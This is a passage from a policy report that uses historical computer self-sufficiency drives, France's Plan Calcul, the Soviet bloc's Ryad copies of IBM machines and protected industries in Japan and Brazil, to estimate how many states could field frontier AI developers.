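# What past national self-sufficiency drives predict about the number of frontier AI developers

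## What is being counted and how past programmes are judged

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, come from a handful of companies, most of them American. Other governments mostly rent access to those systems or download models that some developers, many of them Chinese, release for free. A growing number want AI of their own, and the projects they back are usually called sovereign AI. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) describes this as the idea that nations should maintain AI capabilities that no foreign state or company controls. The motives it lists include concerns about backdoors in critical infrastructure, poor service in the national language, and the risk of depending on a foreign supplier in a trade war.

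If many governments try to build frontier AI, how many will succeed? The number affects how hard developers race one another and whether anyone could negotiate limits on what they build and verify compliance.

Two think-tank studies from early 2026 suggest that very few countries could build frontier AI on their own. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, judge self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips to models, infeasible for almost any country. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, conclude that most countries cannot feasibly train frontier models at all. Some European AI executives disagree. In the October 2026 debate over whether Europe should give up on frontier AI, the chief executive of the translation company DeepL said "We need our own models", and Arthur Mensch of the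 French developer Mistral warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it quit (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

Both studies base their conclusions on who controls the inputs today. That is a good reason for pessimism, but states have tried before to make things that seemed out of reach, and some succeeded. The record of their successes and failures is a different kind of evidence.

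### Training, adapting and running a model

A frontier developer is an organisation that can train frontier models itself. Training uses an enormous number of calculations to adjust a model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs are good. Developers run these calculations on large clusters of AI chips, which are processors specialised for that kind of arithmetic. The total number of calculations is the model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, roughly 24 times as many, though it marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative.

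A government that announces a national model may mean something much smaller than a frontier model. It may pay for a weaker model that its own researchers train from scratch, as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute did with Falcon, which briefly topped a leaderboard of open models in mid-2023. It may adapt a foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, by training it a little further on local text and laws and giving it a local name. Or it may run somebody else's model in a data centre on its own soil. Even then, the chips in the data centre are usually foreign, since Nvidia alone has around 80% of the world market for AI chips by Dale's figures.

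The differences between these arrangements become clear when the foreign supplier cuts off access. A country that rents a foreign model loses it. A country that has adapted an open-weight model keeps its current version but gets no successor. A country that trains its own models, even mediocre ones, can continue training for as long as its chips last. Only a country whose developers already train at the frontier has a chance of staying there, and it still needs new chips.

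Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates this because the resulting model looks home-made. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. Whether or not the accusation is true, distillation requires a stronger model to copy from. It can bring a follower close to the leader, but it seems unlikely to put the follower ahead on its own.

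Supplier states can also cut off the chips, or the machines that make them. An export control is a law or order that requires a licence to supply a technology to foreigners, and denial is the broader term for refusing or withdrawing access. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and under American pressure it is barred from selling those machines to China. Tanner and colleagues observe that such controls have pushed other governments towards building at home. Denial can therefore raise or lower the count, because it prompts more attempts but makes each one harder.

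### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

A frontier model is one about as capable as the best in existence, but "about" is imprecise. California's legislature tried to make the definition precise in its 2025 law on large AI developers (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), which defines a frontier model as any broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

A compute threshold lets a developer know before training starts whether it will cross the line, but compute is an unreliable guide to capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On an early-2026 version, xAI's Grok 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 139, although Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train and DeepSeek-R1 took roughly a ninetieth of that. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150, yet Epoch estimates, again speculatively,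 that it falls below the Californian threshold. The legislators seem to have anticipated this problem, since they ordered a yearly review to keep the definition in line with the actual frontier.

Ranking models by capability works better, though it does not give a clear cutoff either. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for much more than three months, so it makes sense to treat companies that keep trading first place as a single leading group. In Epoch's table from mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both scored 161, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 155 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max 153. A cutoff just low enough to include the Google model in the leading group would exclude Alibaba's by two points, but the margins of error are several points wide.

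With that caution, the United States is the only state that certainly has frontier developers in late 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China comes second, with dozens of companies making competitive models and an average lag of seven months in Epoch AI's data for 2023 to 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Whether China has frontier developers therefore depends on whether "about as capable" allows a lag of seven or eight months. No other state qualifies on either reading. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that Mistral Large 4, the best model from outside the two countries, trails open-weight models from four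 Chinese companies.

A country's rank doesn't show how far it is behind the leading countries, and that gap determines whether it has a frontier developer. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) placed South Korea third in August, and Saillofest's *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (2026) placed France third in October. Both may have been right at the time.

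### Fixed thresholds and moving frontiers

Suppose two people take up running. One wants to finish ten kilometres in under an hour. Whether she takes two years or five, she will have achieved the same thing as a faster learner. The other wants to run with the leading group in the city race. He may improve every season and still finish no closer to them, because they train too.

Some national programmes aim for a fixed threshold, a goal that doesn't change once set, such as a working nuclear weapon or a satellite in orbit. Others chase a moving frontier, a goal that the current leaders keep pushing forward, as they did in computers. A lag, the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower matching it, affects these two kinds of programme very differently.

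In AI, catching up with the leaders is harder than reaching a particular score. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer seven months behind is about 8 points down. If it also improves by 14 points a year, it will reach any given score seven months after the leaders but never catch up with them. To draw level within two years, it must gain about 18 points a year throughout, nearly 30% more than the leaders.

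Forecasters at Sentinel have asked the question in the second form. They gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the index by March 2027, roughly the level Claude Fable 5 reached in June 2026. But if the leaders gain 14 points a year, they will be at about 171 by then, so China could reach 160 and still be no nearer the frontier than before.

Which form is the right one depends on why anyone is counting. "At the frontier" moves. "Able to do a given dangerous thing" does not, and for safety it is often the dangerous thing that matters. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government testers set Moonshot's Kimi K3 a simulated attack on a corporate network, 32 steps long, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for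 the strongest American models. As a measure of closeness to the frontier that is a poor result. Yet in one attempt out of ten it completed the whole attack, something only four publicly released closed models had done in the institutes' earlier tests. (The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder.)

Moonshot had also announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that public weights let companies and governments customise a model and run it on their own systems. Once weights are public, the number of states with access to the model's capabilities has very little to do with the number of states that have developers. California's legislators similarly wrote that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

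### Five outcomes

A self-sufficiency drive is a sustained state effort to make at home a technology that the country now gets from abroad. (Autarky, doing without foreigners entirely, is the extreme version.) Such drives have ended in roughly five ways:

1. The country matched the leaders. Its own product was about as good as the best available, and stayed so for more than one generation of the technology.
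2. It became independent but remained behind. It could design and make the whole thing without foreign permission, at a lag.
3. It became strong in a part or a niche. The Netherlands has no frontier AI developer, but every maker of the most advanced chips needs ASML.
4. It went back to foreign technology. A domestic industry survived, but on foreign designs, licences or core components.
5. It abandoned the effort, and nothing much took its place.

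This report judges each drive by where it ended up, or where it stands now if it is still going. Matching the best in the world with a single machine for one year does not earn the first outcome, since many programmes have done that. Drives are compared with the leaders of the day rather than with their government's stated aims, because governments revise those aims when things go badly. The scale does not measure whether the money was well spent. A drive that ended in the fourth outcome may still have trained a generation of engineers, and one that reached the second may have been ruinously expensive.

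The first two outcomes are nearly the same when the goal is a fixed threshold, such as building a nuclear bomb, because a country that is independent but behind has usually crossed it already. They remain very different when the frontier keeps moving, as it does in computers, and only the first outcome produces a frontier developer. A single success rate covering both bomb and computer programmes would therefore be wrong for each.

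### Base rates and the unit of counting

A base rate is the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded. A forecaster starts from it, then adjusts for what is different about the current case. Suppose, using invented figures, that 3 of 12 earlier drives in fast-moving technologies matched the leaders. Before considering what makes AI easier or harder, a forecaster would give a new drive a 25% chance of success and expect five successes, on average, from twenty new drives.

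The success rate depends mostly on which past programmes count as comparable to AI. Nuclear weapons and mainframe computers give different rates, and arithmetic can't settle which of them AI resembles. Failures are also easier to forget than successes, which pushes the rate up if nobody looks for them. The samples are tiny, so even a record of no successes in eight attempts would not mean that the chance of success is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would give 1 in 10.

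Twenty AI programmes would also tend to succeed or fail together. Song and colleagues put about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15% in China, so most of the other programmes would depend on the same few suppliers, and one order restricting exports could make many of them fail at once. This doesn't change the average number of successes, but it makes the extremes, no successes or a great many, more likely.

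It also matters whether the count is of developers or states. The United States has three frontier developers by Gul's count, so a fourth American one would intensify the race without adding a state. Some firms are hard to assign to a single country. Google DeepMind began as a British company and is still, Dale notes, Britain's most prominent AI laboratory, but its parent is American. Epoch AI's earlier table lists DeepMind's models under both countries, while its mid-2026 table lists them only under the United States.

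A joint project, meaning one developer that several states fund and govern, has the opposite effect on the count. If ten European states built one together and it reached the frontier, there would be one more frontier developer and ten more governments with a say in what a frontier developer does. In the record of past attempts, such a project counts as one attempt, however many governments fund it.

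## France's Plan Calcul, 1966 to 1975

France tried to build computers first through a national firm and then through a joint project with German and Dutch partners, and by the end of 1975 it had given up on both. The French government had money and a strong motive, but computing was a moving frontier and the leader was American. In the same years, France succeeded in building a hydrogen bomb, which was a fixed threshold.

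### The sale of Bull and the refused computers

Compagnie des Machines Bull was France's leading maker of punched-card machines and computers. By early 1964 it was running out of money, and the American company General Electric offered to buy a stake. The government rejected the offer and tried to arrange a French rescue, but the rescue was too small, and the government let General Electric take control later that year. *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique* (Beltran and Griset, 2006) describes Bull's passing under American influence as one of the pressures that made the government act. Another was American reluctance to sell France the powerful computers it wanted for hydrogen bomb calculations.

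That reluctance was official policy. In April 1964, in National Security Action Memorandum No. 294, the White House told its agencies to withhold any help likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of France's nuclear warheads and the missiles or aircraft to carry them. The ban covered "sale of equipment" but did not mention computers, so officials had to decide case by case which machines counted. By the end of the year, two computer sales were awaiting a decision. In a *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk wrote that the issue was largely whether blocking the sales would hold back the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade, and he put off answering. He also urged Washington to let France have 63 kilograms of uranium-235, since a refusal would cause only "minor technical inconvenience" and would break a 1959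 agreement.

Historians disagree about when Washington refused to let France have the computers. Mounier-Kuhn (2013), in *Les supercalculateurs*, dates the refusal of an export licence to May 1965. Beltran and Griset date the refusal of a Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, to May 1966, two months before French ministers launched their plan. The date affects whether the embargo can explain the plan. Kuo (2022), in *Plan Calcul*, draws on several confidential government reports from 1965 about the computer industry. If the refusal came only in May 1966, planning was already well under way, and the refusal can at most have sped it up.

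### A national champion for mid-range machines

The Plan Calcul ("computing plan") had an industrial part and a research part. A new government office, the Délégation à l'informatique, ran the plan under Robert Galley, an engineer from the uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte. At the end of 1966 two small French computer makers merged to form the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). Large French electrical and industrial groups owned CII, which was to be the national champion, a firm that a government creates or favours to compete with foreign leaders. The state subsidised it and expected public bodies to favour its machines when buying computers.

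Officials wanted an ordinary company that would sell to a normal range of customers. They hoped to avoid what Kuo calls an arsenal system, in which the state pays for a product, directs its manufacture and then buys it. According to Kuo, the government still ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and client.

Very little of this effort went into the kind of machine that Washington had refused to sell. Mounier-Kuhn writes that the plan targeted mid-range computers for business administration and was very vague about its large scientific computer, the P4. He estimates that CII's Iris 80, released around 1970, roughly matched the IBM 360/60, announced in 1964. That suggests a lag of about six years at the upper end of CII's range, and the 360/60 was not the fastest machine available even in 1964.

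The embargo had also narrowed before CII existed. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise under which the civil side of France's Atomic Energy Commission could buy large American computers but its weapons division still could not. The civil side had its Control Data 6600 a year later and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. By 1969, Mounier-Kuhn reports, France had 148 large computers of all makes, second in the world to the United States.

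So the embargo gave CII almost no protection. It covered only one laboratory, which wanted a machine that CII wasn't building, and every other French customer could still buy from IBM. An embargo on a whole country gives the local champion a captive market, however poor its products.

### Why customers kept buying IBM

Many of them did, and CII struggled to win them over. Besides IBM, CII also faced American competition from Control Data. Mounier-Kuhn counts 32 Control Data computers in France, seven of them from the 6000 series, which included the machine that the US government had refused to license.

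Part of the trouble was that CII began with other companies' designs. Its first large computer was a version of the Sigma 7, built under licence from the Californian firm Scientific Data Systems. Licensing gets a product on sale quickly, but the leader has already finished the design and is working on the next one by the time the licensee has learned to manufacture it. The licensee also needs permission from abroad again if it wants to build the successor.

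CII could not overcome this disadvantage by spending more. Estimates usually put IBM's spending on developing and launching the System/360 range at about five billion dollars, far more than France could put into one company. IBM could also spread its costs over customers around the world, while CII depended mainly on one national market. Because CII sold few machines, it had little to spend on its next range, which made that range harder to sell.

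The preference for CII in public purchasing should have helped most, but it shows how weak such a rule can be. Many state buyers preferred IBM because a department that already ran its payroll on IBM machines had programs and trained staff that it could not simply move to a CII computer. Officials had to argue for the preference one purchase at a time, so the market was far from closed. In 1968 Galley's office was exchanging letters with the ministries of equipment and transport over individual choices, including the computers for air traffic control.

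SPERAC, the national champion for printers, disk drives and other peripherals, did no better. Mounier-Kuhn's *Les périphériques, un objet central* notes that it did not last long. Competitive tenders and a wide choice of suppliers had preserved competition in that part of the industry.

### Unidata and ICL

By the early 1970s it was fairly clear that France alone was too small a market for CII. In 1973 CII joined the German company Siemens and the Dutch company Philips in Unidata, a European computer group meant to be big enough to compete with IBM. Each partner was to design part of a common range, which all three would sell through a shared network. In principle this solved the worst of CII's problems, because the three firms could share development costs and each brought a home market.

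Unidata lasted about two years. Siemens was by far the strongest partner in computers, which raised the prospect of a European industry run from Munich. One of CII's owners, the Compagnie générale d'électricité, competed with Siemens in electrical equipment and disliked the arrangement. In 1975 the government of Valéry Giscard d'Estaing withdrew from Unidata and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull. Giscard had handled the sale of Bull to General Electric as finance minister in 1964, and General Electric had sold its computer business to the American firm Honeywell in 1970. The merged company was majority French-owned and relied on Honeywell for much of its technology. Unidata broke up without CII. Philips left the mainframe business, and Siemens was soon selling large computers made by Fujitsu of Japan.

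The Plan Calcul ended in the fourth of the scale's five outcomes, in which a domestic industry survives on foreign designs. Unidata failed too, but counting it as a separate case would count CII's failure twice. Unidata's break-up does suggest that pooling money is not enough. The partners had more resources together than France had alone, but they fell out over who would control those resources before anyone could learn whether they were sufficient.

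Britain's champion, International Computers Limited (ICL), started from a better position than CII. It was formed in 1968 in a merger that the government encouraged and helped finance. It had a much larger share of its home market than CII ever had, and it designed its own machines, including a new range launched in 1974. For about a decade it stayed independent but lagged behind IBM. Then it ran short of money, and in 1981 the government had to guarantee its loans. ICL turned to Fujitsu for advanced chips, and in 1990 Fujitsu bought 80% of the company. ICL therefore ended up in much the same position as CII, fifteen years later. This is some evidence that French mistakes, such as the choice of owners or the quarrel with Siemens, don't fully explain the French result. Both countries were also trying to keep up with IBM, which could outspend them every year.

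The most durable product of the Plan Calcul was IRIA, the Institut de recherche d'informatique et d'automatique, which the government founded in January 1967 to work between the universities and industry. Beltran and Griset report that in its first years public pay scales kept some specialists away, French industry offered few partners, and critics complained both that it was too academic and that it meddled outside its field. In 1971 its researchers feared that the government would dismantle it. Reforms the next year confirmed its research role but capped its staff and budget. Now called Inria, it is still France's national institute for computer science. In the 1970s its Cyclades network, led by Louis Pouzin, tried out ideas that the designers of the internet later used. The institute's work did not make France a leading computer maker, but its research skills remained useful after the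 Iris 80 computer became obsolete.

### Did the American refusals work?

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968. The gap of eight and a half years was the longest among the five nuclear powers of the time, while China took less than three years. The dates alone don't show whether the computer embargo slowed the French hydrogen bomb program.

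The fullest insider account, *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008), attributes the bomb's delay mainly to the defence ministry's refusal to pay for hydrogen bomb research and to scientists' failure to work out how to make the fuel burn. It gives computing power less weight. Pierre Billaud directed the weapons laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966. The laboratory already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, one of the fastest machines of the early 1960s. In June 1965 the head of its fusion group wanted all the available computing power for a new simulation program. Billaud refused because he thought they needed a new idea more than a better calculation, and he eventually removed the group's head.

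In April 1967, Michel Carayol proposed using X-rays from a fission explosion to compress a hydrogen bomb's fusion fuel, six months before even the civil side of the Atomic Energy Commission received its Control Data 6600.

Billaud had reasons to tell the story this way. He lost his post in 1966 under pressure from a government that wanted faster results, and his account blames politicians for starving the work of resources and then panicking. Yet de Gaulle conceded, after visiting Limeil that January, that the authorities had been evading the question. A stronger objection to Billaud's account is that Carayol's idea grew out of an odd effect that colleagues had noticed in their computer runs. With a faster machine, they might have run more cases and seen it sooner. The embargo may have delayed France by some months, but a delay of years seems unlikely.

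The claim that the embargo backfired is no stronger. The embargo annoyed the French government and probably helped the Plan Calcul win approval, but the plan did not produce a serious rival to American companies, and France remained one of their best customers.

Meanwhile Washington's own commitment weakened. *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (Tertrais, 2011) reports, based on declassified files, that President Nixon decided in 1970 to help the French nuclear programme. The next year he loosened the limits on computer exports, according to the Wilson Center's summary of *National Security Decision Memorandum 103* (1971). But the most advanced machines remained out of reach, and the weapons division wanted a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600.

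By 1975 Control Data had applied for a licence to sell France a large computer despite the ban, after encouraging signals from Kissinger and the Pentagon. IBM was furious, because officials had always told it that such sales were forbidden. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt proposed approving one large computer and letting the French choose the maker, which would quiet IBM's complaints. They doubted that France would offer much in return for a single computer, such as signing the treaty limiting nuclear tests. Kissinger rejected the proposal.

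Kissinger changed his mind within a year, and in May 1976 his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended approving the 7600. He argued that refusing it would not stop France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". France could also improvise by combining several less advanced American computers it already owned. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford told Giscard that he still had a problem with IBM to sort out, "but I have made the decision".

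The American refusal to sell France advanced computers lost most of its purpose once France had a hydrogen bomb. Computing had no comparable threshold, because the frontier kept moving. A decade after the Plan Calcul began, French warhead designers were still asking for an American computer.

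## The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM computers

Unlike CII, the Soviet Union had a captive market. Western export controls kept out most American computers, and Soviet planners decided which factory supplied which customer, so few customers could insist on an IBM. From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies used that market to build their own version of IBM's System/360, making thousands of working machines without IBM's permission. By CIA estimates, their second family of copies was as many years behind IBM's originals as the first had been.

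### Why the Soviet Union gave up on its own designs

Soviet engineers had started well. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) dates the first Soviet computer that stored its own program to 1951, two years after Britain's first and one year after the first American ones. No other country in continental Europe had one yet.

The Soviets then fell behind, partly because the state did not want many computers. Soviet institutes used them for scientific calculation, while American firms found a huge market for them in payrolls and stock records. Goodman argues that the Soviet armed forces could have had better machines sooner if they had pressed for them. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimates that the Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with about 16,000 made in the United States. The Soviet machines also had small memories and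 differed so much from one another that users could rarely share programs.

IBM had dealt with that last problem in April 1964, when it announced System/360, a range of computers from small to large that could run the same programs. A customer who outgrew one machine could move to a bigger one without rewriting their programs. Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360* describes it as the first product family to allow this. A Soviet family, the Ural series, appeared at about the same time. It was hard to program and poorly suited to office work, and Goodman doubts that the factory ever made more than 1,000 of the machines.

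In 1966 the Soviet government ordered a new family of computers, called Ryad ("row" or "series"). The following January, a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended that Ryad adopt IBM's architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs rely on rather than the circuits that execute them. A Soviet computer with this architecture could in principle run programs that IBM and its customers had already written. V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, a later chief designer, reports in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that practically every organisation in the project agreed with the recommendation.

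The argument went on for almost three more years, but it was mostly about whom to copy. V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary design, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that officials first hoped for French help but did not get it. Bashir Rameev, the designer of the Ural series, wanted to follow ICL in Britain and Siemens in Germany, whose machines used an American design similar to IBM's. Both firms were willing to help, but the government did not find the foreign currency for licences in time. In December 1969 it made the final decision to copy IBM, and Rameev left the project.

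By then, hardly anyone defended a wholly Soviet design. According to Levin, nobody in the country would seriously try to write a full set of system software. Dorodnitsyn told officials in 1969 that the Soviet stock of programs roughly matched the American stock of 1960.

The preference for IBM may have been older than the official record suggests. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, writes that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked a decision to follow System/360 about ten years earlier. If this account is right, about five years passed between the initial decision and the final commitment.

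### How the copying worked

Ryad, officially the Unified System, became a joint effort of the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland in 1969. Przhijalkovskiy puts its workforce at 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers. Soviet institutes in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow each designed a model, East Germany designed another, and Bulgaria built disk drives. Hungary instead made a small French computer under licence from CII, and this machine could not run IBM's programs.

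IBM's documents were the designers' most useful resource. The company had to explain System/360 to customers worldwide, and Levin remembers translated IBM manuals on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops. CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concludes that IBM's technical information, some public and some proprietary, helped more than captured hardware did.

The Soviet Union secretly acquired an unknown number of IBM System/360s in the mid-to-late 1960s, according to CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that programmers could travel to East Germany in 1970 to work on an IBM machine, and that his Moscow institute had a second-hand one running in 1971. The Soviet Union also bought some IBM systems legally, which entitled it to take part in SHARE, a club where IBM users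 exchanged programs.

The designers knew from all this what each instruction had to do, but they still had to work out for themselves how to make circuits do it. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) called the result effectively reverse engineering. A year later Goodman preferred "functional duplication", because the bloc had not reproduced IBM's components or manufacturing methods. East Germany came closest to a true copy. Its engineers took IBM equipment apart and measured it, and the CIA estimated that they needed at least 7,000 person-years to reach production prototypes. Their ES-1040 was the most reliable of the early Ryads and ran an unmodified IBM operating system.

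Software was harder to move to the Soviet models. IBM's microcode, the stored sequences of elementary steps that carry out each instruction, depended on the timing of IBM's circuits and was practically useless on Soviet ones, so Soviet programmers had to write their own. Adapting the operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them.

Goodman estimates that IBM and its customers had put several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years into developing software. Once a compatible computer worked, each additional program cost almost nothing to copy. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) says that a team would need one to four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor, while a novice could duplicate a program at once. Even so, many Ryads had too little memory to run the programs their owners could copy, and there were too few trained people to adapt the software.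 Distillation and open-weight models offer AI developers today a shortcut comparable to copying software.

### The lag in the CIA's estimates

Serial production of the first Ryads began at the end of 1972 instead of in 1970 as planned, and in 1973 the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* called the effort "in serious trouble". A senior Soviet planner had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000 machines for the five years to 1975. The CIA estimated that the bloc actually built about 1,700.

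CIA analysts gave different figures for how far behind this left the bloc. In 1977 they estimated that the technology the Soviet Union was bringing into military and industrial use was roughly ten years behind. In 1980 they wrote that the bloc had been "approximately seven years" behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. The second figure is a better measure of the lag because it compares products with products.

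The most detailed estimates date from March 1985. They mostly compare when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | Estimated American lead in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers (16-bit) | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes (the Ryads) | 7 to 8 years |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5 to 10 years |
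| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years |

Another CIA report, from that November, put the lag in computer hardware as a whole at four to ten years. That range covers different technologies, so comparing it with the earlier seven-year figure doesn't show whether the lag had shrunk or grown. Only the mainframe row can be compared with the earlier figure. The first Ryad family copied System/360 and the second copied its successor, System/370. Each reached its first customers seven to eight years after the original. For ordinary users, the CIA added about four more years to account for the quantity, quality and price of the machines.

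These estimates come from an adversary's analysts, who relied heavily on Soviet publications and sales brochures and saw little of military computing. But delivery dates are easier to check than most intelligence, and Soviet dates agree with the estimates. Przhijalkovskiy lists the first four IBM-compatible models as complete between 1971 and 1973, six to eight years after IBM's first System/360s appeared in 1965.

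The CIA's forecasts were less reliable. In 1980 it predicted that the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s in the late 1980s, a lag of about fifteen years. By 1985 it believed the first model of a third Ryad family was already in production, and suspected the family copied IBM machines of the late 1970s. Part of the discrepancy arises because the 1980 forecast was about computers in use, while the 1985 assessment was about computers just entering production, but the forecast still seems to have underestimated the bloc.

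### Why the lag did not close

An imitator cannot start until the leader has shown its design. It then has to decide what to copy, collect the information, design its own circuits and equip its factories. The Soviet Union took five and a half years to decide what to copy, counting from IBM's announcement to the final decision in December 1969, although some design work went on in the meantime. When serial production of the first Ryads began, IBM had been selling System/370 for more than a year.

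Indecision can't fully explain the lag, because the lag was just as long for the second family of computers, when the bloc had much less to argue about. By then it had already chosen IBM and had factories and trained staff.

Components were a harder problem to solve. Until 1974 Soviet industry made few of the integrated circuits the Ryads needed, and the military got first choice of the good ones. The early models reached only about a quarter of their planned memory capacity. The circuits in the largest of them, the ES-1050, ran so hot that some machines reportedly stood idle for long periods after installation.

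Low output also kept quality low. Western companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Making chips in very large numbers quickly reveals which manufacturing steps cause defects, so the biggest producers learned fastest.

Buying a foreign factory did not solve this problem. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which the company had stopped producing that year. The plant was rated to make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first eighteen months. The CIA's sources blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

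Production quotas also made it safer for managers to keep making the old model. Goodman explains that a computer factory's most important target might be the number of processors it made, with printers and disk drives counting for less and repairs for very little. Switching to a new model put that target at risk because the factory had to find new suppliers and retrain staff, and a manager who did unusually well could expect a higher target the next year.

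Customers had little power to change this. Goodman quotes a Soviet press report about an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan whose ES-1020 kept overheating because the room had no air conditioning. The computer ran for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen. Ryad's customers could only complain, whereas CII's could switch to IBM, which hurt CII but gave it some feedback. Ryad's captive market guaranteed sales and removed much of the pressure to improve.

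Some Soviet engineers thought that copying at all was a mistake. Goodman's comparisons give them some support. He considers the Ural series the real counterpart of IBM's 1400 series of 1960 and 1961, which would mean that the home-grown design was only four or five years late. But IBM built more than 14,000 of the 1400s in about three years, and the Ural had nothing like their software. Levin defends Ryad on the grounds that it adopted a world standard and brought the country a much better stock of programs than it could have written itself. That seems right for the 1970s. But Ryad also committed the country to following IBM, which was starting to move parts of its operating systems into proprietary microcode that outsiders would find harder to obtain.

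### What a late computer was good for

A computer seven years behind IBM's was good enough for many purposes. The CIA judged in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority military and civilian projects, and that everyone else faced the shortages. Przhijalkovskiy writes that the defence ministry bought no more than 20% of the Ryads. Soviet engineers also designed around weak components. They put three computers on each intercontinental missile to do the work of one. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of a computer.

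Guiding a missile took a fixed amount of computing power, but other military tasks, such as missile defence, needed the fastest machines available. The CIA thought that the lack of a supercomputer had seriously held back Soviet missile defence. An American company had delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and by late 1984 the Soviet Union still had no machine in that class.

Computers helped economic planning less than the leadership had hoped. Soviet managers mostly used them for routine work such as scheduling and personnel files. In 1977 the CIA dismissed schemes for running the whole economy by computer as unrealistic.

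Ryad fits the second of the report's five outcomes, independent but behind. The bloc was never fully independent, because it copied American designs and bought or smuggled in Western components and machinery. But it had no licence that IBM could revoke, and it could keep producing what it had learned to make.

To catch up, the bloc would have had to copy each generation of IBM machines before IBM released the next. IBM took about six years to go from System/360 to System/370. A copier that needed three years would have been selling the same generation as IBM about half the time. The bloc needed seven or eight years, so each original was already out of date when its copy arrived. Even if the bloc had copied faster, it would eventually have had to design something IBM had not made first.

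Goodman notes that Japanese companies also copied IBM's architecture, with much more success. They wanted to win over IBM's customers, who would switch only if the copy was at least as good a bargain as the original.

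## Protected computer industries in Japan and Brazil

Japan and Brazil also shut out foreign computers, but their governments chose to do so, and private companies made most of the local machines. Japan's computer makers went on to export mainframes, and its chipmakers took most of the world market for memory chips. Brazil's makers of small computers stayed three to five years behind the world market until the government opened the Brazilian market to foreigners in the early 1990s.

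### How Japan bargained with IBM

In the late 1950s Japan still relied on IBM and other foreign suppliers. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a domestic industry, and it had bargaining power because IBM needed its approval before IBM Japan could send profits home. Talks began in April 1960. Shimamoto (2021) reports in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* that by December NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and several other Japanese companies had licences to IBM's basic patents on identical terms. IBM also agreed to wait two years before making computers in Japan, which delayed local production of its popular 1401 until 1963.

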